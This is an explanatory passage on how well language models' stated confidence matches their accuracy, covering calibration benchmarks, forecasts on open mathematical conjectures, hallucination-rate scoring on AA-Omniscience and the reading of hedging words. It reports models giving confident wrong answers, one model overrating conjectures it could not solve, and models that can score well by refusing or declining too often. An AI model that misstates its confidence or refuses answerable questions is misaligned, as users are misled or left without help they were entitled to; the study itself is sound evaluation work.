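Noise alone can produce this pattern, without any bias towards high confidence. Suppose that half the questions in a large pool are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. A model can tell the two kinds apart only three times in four. Of the questions that look easy to it, three quarters are easy, so its best estimate for them is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. For the questions that look hard, the best estimate is 60%. A model that states these two numbers is perfectly calibrated on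 the whole pool, but not on either half:

| Test | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Easy questions only | 75% | 90% | −15 points |
| Hard questions only | 65% | 50% | +15 points |

The model would appear overconfident if tested only on the hard questions and underconfident if tested only on the easy ones. Michael and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation for their results, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does when the difficulty changes.

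Noise is a less plausible explanation for overconfidence on LifeEval, because the prompt specifies the margin of error and the model doesn't have to estimate how hard the question is. Even so, for every 10-point drop in the best achievable probability, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in the ordinary chat models and about 2 in the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In Claude Haiku 3 it rose by the full 10, so the model's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the question.

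The hard-easy effect also complicates comparisons between models on the same test, since a test is easier for a stronger model. Kim and colleagues showed 19 models the same 198 portraits. Most of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 were overconfident, including Llama 4 Maverick, by 29 points. Four weeks later they tested five new releases, and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy. Most of the difference between these two models' overconfidence comes from accuracy. Llama's accuracy was 34 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, while its mean confidence, 87.5%, was only about 5 points lower.

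Some of the improvement was in how well the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For most of the June models, confidence differed by 2 points or less between the two. The difference was 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.3 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, both July releases. These two models also had the best Brier scores of the 19, at 0.073 and 0.070.

The size of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy depends on how researchers calculate accuracy. Kim and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points, using an accuracy figure in which real photographs account for half the total weight. Only a third of the images were real, and the model's errors were on those. It was right on 92.4% of all the images, which would make it underconfident by about 9.5 points.

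*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* also compares the two July models, using 123 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90% or higher, so a user could not have picked out the doubtful ones by looking for low numbers. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence in that range and got 95% of them right. It gave another 20 a confidence of 80–89% and got 65% of those right. In a harder condition, where the evidence was buried, Fable's accuracy fell by about 9 points and its mean confidence by about 4, another example of the hard-easy effect.

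### Comparing models with the Brier score

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions for ConfidenceBench and kept them private so that developers could not train on them. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning and a quarter require precise arithmetic. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The rest are "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models, counting three settings of GPT-5 separately, answered all the questions three times. One human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute for each.

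The table gives some of the results. The last column is the Brier skill score, which adjusts for accuracy and is calculated here from the published averages.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
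| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score because Gemini was right more often, while Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer had the lowest accuracy of the top four in the table but the most informative confidence. One person is too few to support a claim about people in general, and the volunteer's minute of searching further weakens the comparison with the models.

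Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence in every answer. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the newest. It stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. Overconfidence was common among the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. The researchers chose the questions to expose particular failures of calibration, so the scores are a poor guide to how the models would do on everyday requests.

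### Forecasting success on open problems

The largest gap comes from mathematics. On August 12, 2026, Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved spaces. They asked for conjectures that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them until September 1, with web access and other copies of itself as reviewers.

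The researchers removed 13 of the 100 conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and five had no clear true-or-false statement or omitted a required condition from the original problem. The model settled nine of the remaining 87 with computer-checked proofs, while its forecasts implied it would settle about 54. The exclusions made little difference, since the model settled 13 of the full 100 and its mean forecast for them was 62.4%.

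| Forecast | Conjectures | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every conjecture would get. The forecasts were more useful for ranking the conjectures than as probabilities. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start with the highest-rated ones. The AUROC is a rough estimate, though, because there were only nine successes, and several of those were variants of each other solved by the same method.

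The model chose the problems, but that does not excuse its forecasts. If a model is calibrated, 60% of the problems it rates at 60% will turn out to be solvable, even if it picked them for their high ratings. The study has no forecasts below 50%, though, so it can't show whether the model would have been 51 points overconfident on an ordinary selection of conjectures. It might have correctly given most of them 2%. The request may also have raised the numbers. If the model could not find 100 conjectures with a real chance of at least 50%, it had to overrate some of them to supply a full list.

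This task also differs from the others because the model made its forecasts before doing the work, so it had no finished answer to check for mistakes. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. Its one forecast of 90% was for a problem that it only managed to reduce to another unsolved problem.

### How the number depends on the asking

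A model's stated confidence can change with the prompt. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an early version of ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for one answer to a science question and its probability, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.234. When it asked for the four best guesses with a probability for each, and only the top guess was scored, the ECE fell to 0.065. The second prompt reduced overconfidence but barely improved how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The method resembles asking people to consider why they might be wrong, which is a remedy for human overconfidence.

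In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) developed three measures of this kind of variation. They applied the measures to nine models, mostly from 2024 and including GPT-4o, and to several ways of estimating confidence.

**Robustness** is how little the confidence in an answer changes when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. The researchers asked for confidence in seven ways. They varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10) and the key word ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty"). Two of the versions had the model choose from 13 phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the resulting numbers. Stated confidence scored 0.904 on average, so the numbers for a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o did better, at 0.945, but its confidence in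 one answer, about a children's television series, ranged from 5% to 95%. The smallest model scored 0.751, hardly better than random numbers (0.728). Some of this spread comes from converting phrases into numbers. "Almost certain" counts as 95%, so a model that writes "100%" when asked for a percentage has no phrase for the same level of confidence.

**Stability** is how little the confidence changes between answers that mean the same thing, such as "ovary" and "the ovary". The score has the same form as before, and stated confidence scored 0.993, which is almost perfect.

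**Sensitivity** is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence scored 0.065 on average, below the 0.091 for random numbers. When asked the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral Large gave several answers, including drama, rap, rock and reggae, with 85% to 95% confidence in each. This makes the high stability score less impressive, since a model that always gives 95% confidence is perfectly stable. Sensitivity also varied between models, and GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B all scored higher than the random numbers.

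Sensitivity also has a weakness, because it ignores the direction of a difference in confidence. GPT-4o gave 90% confidence to "ovary", the right answer to one question, and 95% to "Fallopian", a wrong answer. The five-point difference counts in the model's favour even though it was more confident in the wrong answer.

Xia and colleagues show why the older measures can miss this problem. They simulated an estimator that judges how hard a question is without using the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which would look excellent in a published test. Such an estimator can identify difficult questions, but it cannot help a user choose between two conflicting answers to the same question.

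The prompt's wording can also suggest a number. The ConfidenceBench prompt defines 25 as a random guess among four options. On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly gave 25%, although their guesses were right far more often than that. They might have given a different number without the hint.

Rounding to multiples of five does little harm. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' percentages were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. But rounding to the nearest five moves a number by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score of an otherwise accurate forecast. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded almost every time and had an ECE of 0.063, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rounded about half the time and had an ECE of 0.098. Using only two or three values is more harmful, because many right and wrong answers then get the same confidence.

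Evaluators must also decide what to do when a model gives no usable number. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in the required form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", so the study leaves out some of the clearest expressions of doubt. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, to stop models from improving their scores by refusing hard questions. But most refusals occurred on the questions about words in books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, often for reasons other than doubt.

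### What training and reasoning do to stated confidence

Companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's judgements of which answers are better. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally made the token probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less well calibrated, probably because it rewards a model for concentrating probability on the answer people prefer, whether or not that probability matches how often the answer is right. Stated percentages seemed less affected. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated percentages had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07, compared with 0.14 when its confidence was measured as the share of ten repeated answers that agreed.

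That advantage has not held for models in general. Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence had a better Brier score than token probabilities in only two of the nine models they tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The conversational format may contribute to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

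Reasoning appears to help, though the evidence is mixed. In 2023, having a model write out its steps before answering did not improve its stated confidence. On LifeEval, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and the chat models 0.150. All the models had instructions to reason step by step, so the difference must come from something else, such as their training in reasoning or their size. GPT-5 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with different amounts of reasoning. Its Brier score on ConfidenceBench was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. The last two differ by less than the variation between runs, so any benefit seems to level off by the standard setting.

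Evaluators also have to rely more on the stated number when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has written "the answer should be C" in its working, it will assign a very high probability to the letter C in its final answer, however uncertain it was earlier. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to compare the stated number with the probability assigned to the answer.

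One way to reward calibration directly is to give a model 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that training a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, this way lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model still used a few high values, and changed how often it used each one until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

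The cause is that a model learns only from the numbers it writes during this training, and beforehand fewer than 5% of its answers had a confidence below 50%. Suppose it has a 30% chance of being right but writes "95%" on 99 attempts out of 100 and "30%" on the other one. The paper's formula implies that the push towards "30%" is about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote the two numbers equally often. The paper's remedy is to first train the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence evenly. The target for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that attempt. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. Across 16 tests and five versions of the reward, this preparation improved both calibration and discrimination with little or no loss of accuracy.

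### Which developers publish calibration results

Almost all the figures in this section come from academics and independent researchers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. The exception they mention is OpenAI's older technical report on GPT-4, which documented how RLHF affected that model's calibration. The later OpenAI reports in their review did not include such results. Their review dates from around May 2026, so it does not cover models released since September. The newest models in the studies above date from July.

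Some public leaderboards fill part of the gap. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, publishes a calibration error based on models' stated confidence for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, but ranks the models by accuracy. Because the exam is meant to be very hard, the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence rises with difficulty, will tend to make models look more overconfident there than on the questions most people ask.

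## How should a test score "I don't know"?

Most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so they reward guessing. Suppose the first of the two drug models in the opening example had declined to answer the 20 questions it was unsure about, instead of hedging. It would have avoided 8 wrong answers but lost 12 right ones, and its accuracy would have dropped from 90% to 78%. A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put it well behind the second model, which answered all 100.

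The same is true at any level of knowledge. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examines ten popular benchmarks used to compare models. Nine of them, including Humanity's Last Exam and the software repair benchmark SWE-bench, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. In four of the ten, a language model marks the answers, so a wrong guess will occasionally be marked right.

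Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern can predict. If 20% of the examples in a very large training set are facts that appear there exactly once, a raw model that is roughly calibrated will give wrong answers to at least about 20% of questions drawn from the same mix. They don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Whether a chatbot learns to reply that way depends on its later training, and they argue that benchmarks push this training towards guessing. Their proof about benchmarks covers only which strategy scores best, not how much of any real model's guessing comes from the benchmarks.

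### Announcing a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a stated threshold such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is zero when *p*(1 − *t*) = (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* = *t*. A model therefore gets a higher expected score by answering when *p* is above the threshold and abstaining when it is below. The table applies the rule to the drug example, comparing the model that answers all 100 questions (90 right, 10 wrong) with the one that abstains on its 20 doubtful questions (78 right, 2 wrong).

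| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Answers everything | Declines 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90 | 78 |
| 50% | 1 | 80 | 76 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | 72 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 60 |

The order changes between 50% and 75% because the 20 doubtful answers were right 60% of the time. Giving them raises the score only when the threshold is below 60%.

The paper's first version gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point is 67%, so a model that followed the instruction not to answer below 75% would miss out on points, on average, whenever its chance of being right was between 67% and 75%.

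Examiners have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a question with five options, a quarter-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 20%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

The proposal differs from earlier hallucination tests by stating the threshold in the question and by applying the rule to the main benchmarks instead of adding another specialised test. If the threshold is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no model can be best under every penalty unless it is always right. When the threshold is stated, one model can adapt to each penalty. A developer whose model abstains may gain on one specialised test but lose on all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

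An evaluator can also use the thresholds to check a model's confidence without asking it for a number. Kalai and colleagues call the desired result behavioural calibration. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions when the threshold is 50% and gets 64 right. If it still answers 78 when the threshold is 90%, and gets 63 right, it is not following the instruction, since only 81% of those answers are right. It should have answered fewer questions and got more than 90% of them right. A model can pass this check and still make a few wild guesses, if it has enough near-certain answers to stay above 90% overall.

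### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

The best-known current test that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tried them on models from many companies, and kept the set difficult. Models answer from memory, with no web search. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This instruction is vaguer than a stated confidence threshold.

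A second model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. The main score, called the Omniscience Index, is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

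An error therefore costs as much as a right answer earns, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator contains only the questions the model did not answer correctly. Two new invented models, again called A and B, show the effect of this on 100 questions:

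| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 24 | 90% | 37.5% |
| B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 28 | 20% | 23% |

Of model A's 96 answers, 36 are false, but someone who reads that it has a 90% hallucination rate will probably think that nine in ten are. Readers can also easily misjudge how the models compare, because A's hallucination rate is four and a half times B's, while an answer from A is only about 1.6 times as likely to be wrong as one from B.

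A high rate also doesn't prove that a model guesses recklessly. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 90 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and the index rewards it for answering every question. But its hallucination rate is 100%, because all ten questions it didn't get right were errors, not abstentions. The rate counts a well-founded belief that turns out to be false the same way as a wild guess, even though it is often described as the tendency to guess when a model doesn't know.

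A low rate can be just as misleading. When the test launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model, 26%, with an accuracy of 16%. That works out to about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions.

The hallucination rate can even rise when a model learns something. If model A learned the answer to one of the four questions it had declined, it would have 61 right answers and the same 36 errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 90% to 92%. Its index score would correctly rise by one point.

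### Results from 2025 and 2026

Artificial Analysis launched the test on 16 November 2025 with 36 models. According to the launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8, only a little above break-even, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, compared with 64% for Grok 4. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and had an index of about −10.

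By September 2026 the leading models scored well above zero, and two of them were good real-life counterparts to models A and B. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an index of 42 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, which works out at 7 or 8 errors per 100 questions. Astra answered 63% correctly and had a rate of 51%, or about 19 errors. Their scores are almost equal only because the index subtracts one point per error. A user who would lose more from a false answer than they would gain from a true one should prefer Argon.

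In October Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or had already been public, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or had faulty answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table shows recent results on the new version. A tilde marks figures calculated here from the published ones, and every figure in the last column is calculated this way.

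| Model and effort setting | Date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Errors per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | Leaderboard, undated | 79% | ~57% | 67 | 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 17 November 2026 | Not stated | 59% | Not stated | 12–21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 17 November 2026 | Not stated | 55% | Not stated | Not known |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 28 October 2026 | 58% | 11% | 54 | 4–5 |
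| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 28 October 2026 | ~65% | 50% | 48 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 28 October 2026 | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2 |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the GPT-6.2 figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That November article gives no accuracy for GPT-6.2 Astra but ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2, which puts its accuracy between about 65% and 79%. The range of errors in the table follows from those limits. Fable's figures come from the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where the index is now called the Net Score. Because the published figures are rounded, Fable's hallucination rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

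Claude Fable 5.2 has the best index by a wide margin, but its hallucination rate is about five times that of Gemini 4 Carbon. Both results follow from how much it knows. It answered 79 of every 100 questions correctly, and a little over half of the remaining 21 were errors. If few answers were only partially correct, about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Carbon. Carbon is still more reliable when it answers, but by a factor of about two rather than five.

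These companies' models are all scored on the same accuracy-based benchmarks, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%. The incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe can't fully explain guessing, since Google has evidently found a way to make its models abstain despite it.

The version of the test and the effort setting can both change a result considerably. At the same setting, Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis found that scores on the two versions mostly agree, with the index 2 points lower on average, but the hallucination rate evidently changed more than that for some models. On the new version, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A claim that one model hallucinates less than another is only worth repeating if both figures come from the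 same version, and it should state the effort settings.

### Other ways to give credit for abstaining

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, handles abstention differently. It combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, using the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either share is low. With *N* questions in total, this works out as

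F-score = 2 × correct ÷ (*N* + correct + incorrect)

Model A scores 120 ÷ 196 = 0.61 and model B scores 80 ÷ 152 = 0.53, so this measure ranks A first, whereas the Omniscience Index ranks B first. An extra answer adds 1 to the denominator whether it is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. Answering therefore raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, which is about 31% for model A and 26% for model B. This break-even point is never above 50%, and it falls as the score falls, so a worse model has more incentive to guess. Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 of the questions, in 2025, and it uses the same kind of score.

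Jackson and colleagues note that SimpleQA also suggested a simpler alternative, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a chosen penalty for an error. The Omniscience Index is this score with the penalty set at 1.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* tests whether a model declines questions that are unanswerable or leave out necessary information. It describes 20 datasets of such questions and scores the model's abstentions by precision and recall. Suppose 50 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model declines 40 questions, 30 of them unanswerable. Its recall is 60% (30 of the 50 unanswerable questions) and its precision is 75% (30 of its 40 abstentions). The harmonic mean of the two, called F1, is 0.67.

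This sort of scoring measures something different from AA-Omniscience, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. If a question has an answer but the model doesn't know it, "I don't know" is the right reply on AA-Omniscience but lowers precision on AbstentionBench. The Stanford page lists 23 models with average scores from 0.49 to 0.81, but replaces their names with codes. The averages combine F1, precision and recall, so readers can't tell from them whether a low-scoring model abstains too rarely or too often.

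### Can a model win by refusing?

A model that refuses every question can still score well on some of these measures. In the AbstentionBench example, refusing all 100 questions would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The resulting F1 of 0.67 would equal that of the model that refused selectively.

A model that refused every question on AA-Omniscience would have an index of 0, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. They consider the problem rare in practice because the most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. The problem has also shrunk as models have improved, since the leaders now score far above 0. However, a model can still get a perfect hallucination rate of 0% by refusing every question.

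That matters because the rate feeds into a more prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the share left after subtracting the hallucination rate from 100%. A model that refused every question would get all 5 points for not hallucinating. The separate weights can also lower the score of a model near the top of the table when it answers more questions correctly and makes no more errors. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one in every 100 questions, each of which it currently declines. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the overall index. But its 12 errors would now be out of 20 questions not answered correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, taking away 0.14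 points, for a net loss of 0.04.

A more likely problem is a model that declines to answer somewhat too often. In September, Gemini 4 Argon had a much lower hallucination rate than most of its competitors, but its accuracy was 5 points below Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon may have been able to answer fewer questions, or it may have withheld answers that it would have got right, which is the loss that Yona and colleagues simulated. An evaluator could find out by asking the declined questions again and requiring a best guess. If half the guesses were right, the model had declined too often for a test with a threshold of 50%.

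It also helps to compare models by the extra answers one of them gives. Gemini 4 Carbon got 10 more questions right per 100 than Argon and 2 or 3 more wrong, so about four in five of its extra answers were right. Carbon is therefore the better model at any threshold below about 80%, and Argon is better above that.

Refusals don't always express doubt, as the copyright refusals in ConfidenceBench show. A test that gives credit for abstaining should separate "I don't know" from "I'm not allowed to say", or it will reward a restrictive content policy as if it were self-knowledge.

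### Choosing the penalty

No single penalty suits every use. A wrong answer matters little to someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz, but it could lead a nurse checking a dose to do serious harm. The choice of penalty can also change which model scores higher. With no penalty, model A leads model B by 60 to 40, but with a penalty of 1, B leads by 28 to 24. The lead changes at a penalty of 0.83, which corresponds to a threshold of about 45%. With a penalty of 9, A scores −264 and B scores −68, so a model that refused every question would beat both.

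The last of those comparisons is unfair to A and B, however, because the penalty of 9 was applied after they had answered. A good model told to answer only when more than 90% confident would have declined many more questions. This is the strongest reason for stating the threshold in advance. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the real harm of an error, but consider that impractical because harm varies with the problem and the user. They argue that even arbitrary or random thresholds allow a fair comparison as long as the model is told what they are.

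An evaluator who doesn't know which threshold matters can test several and publish all the results. Averaging over every threshold leads back to a familiar measure. Multiply each score by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one costs *t*, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. A model with confidence *c* will answer at every threshold below *c* and abstain at the rest. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is then

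right answer: *c* − *c*²/2  wrong answer: −*c*²/2

Both equal ½ × [*y* − (*c* − *y*)²], with *y* as in the Brier score. This is half the training reward from the previous section, which was 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. A test with one threshold checks a model's confidence only at that threshold, while the Brier score checks it at every threshold and weights them all equally, even though some may matter much more than others to a particular user.

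### Answers that fit none of the categories

Instead of giving a plain answer or saying "I don't know", models often hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories don't cover such replies. The AA-Omniscience categories have the same limitation. "Probably 28.0" contradicts the right answer of 24.8, so it would presumably lose as many points as a flat "28.0", and "Probably 24.8" would score the same as "24.8". The partially correct "25" gets 0 points, the same as not answering, although it would be good enough for most people asking.

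Such scoring can also lead a model to withhold a useful answer. If it is 40% sure of a name and the threshold is 50%, it can expect a better score for saying "I don't know". A historian with an archive to search would rather have the name, with a warning that it is probably wrong. To score that reply properly, a grader must judge whether the warning matches how unsure the model is, which is harder to automate than checking a name against an answer key.

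Stating exact probabilities would avoid the problem, but Kalai and colleagues note that it would make conversation unnatural, for example when a reply gives someone's birthday with 1/365 certainty. They defend three categories as a practical improvement on two, because bluffing is no longer the best reply to every question when a test scores "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer.

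## How is doubt in ordinary prose turned into a number?

To score a reply such as "Probably 28.0", an evaluator has to decide how much doubt "probably" expresses. Longer text adds a second difficulty, because one paragraph can mix claims that sound certain with claims that sound doubtful. Take this answer about an invented lighthouse:

> The lighthouse opened in 1871. It is probably 32 metres tall. It may have had a resident keeper until 1984.

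To score the text, the evaluator first splits it into claims that a fact-checker can verify separately, here the opening year, the height and the keeper's last year. The evaluator then gives each claim a confidence value based on its wording. Once each claim has also been marked right or wrong, the evaluator can compute the Brier score, AUROC and the other measures as usual. The second step is more disputed, and people were arguing about it long before language models existed.

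### Words of estimative probability

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalls that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who had helped produce the report, had about 65% in mind, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the report what odds they had in mind. They had agreed on the wording, but their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

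Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to prevent this. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence they had. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five levels:

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
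| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent's chart gave no number to "possible", which he wanted to keep for events whose odds nobody could estimate. He also wanted to ban modifiers of the word, such as "serious" or "distinct". The agencies never adopted the chart as an official glossary. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought such precision was bogus, and he admitted that many readers wouldn't notice it anyway.

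David Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, tested how far 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers agreed on what such expressions meant as percentages. The analysts most often took "probably" to mean 75%, and about 90% of them answered within 10 points of that. For "possibly", the most common answer was 50%, but only 53% of analysts were within 10 points. Answers for "serious possibility" mostly ranged from 25% to 95%. The policy officers, who read the reports, tended to give lower figures than the analysts who wrote them, as in the 1951 misunderstanding.

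Kent's chart puts confidence in the lighthouse's height at 75%. The analysts most often read "may" as 50%, so an evaluator can use that figure for the claim about the keeper. The opening year is stated without a hedge, so an evaluator might give it 100%, which is how the analysts usually read a plain "are" or "will".

### Lists, trained mappers and model judges

Many evaluators still use a fixed list that gives each phrase a probability. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a 2022 meta-analysis of 35 expressions between "impossible" and "definite". A list is easy to apply, and other researchers can repeat the scoring exactly, but models also write phrases that are on no list, such as "if memory serves". Evaluators also can't fill gaps in a list by subtracting the value of the opposite phrase from 100%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*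 (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) shows that people's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%.
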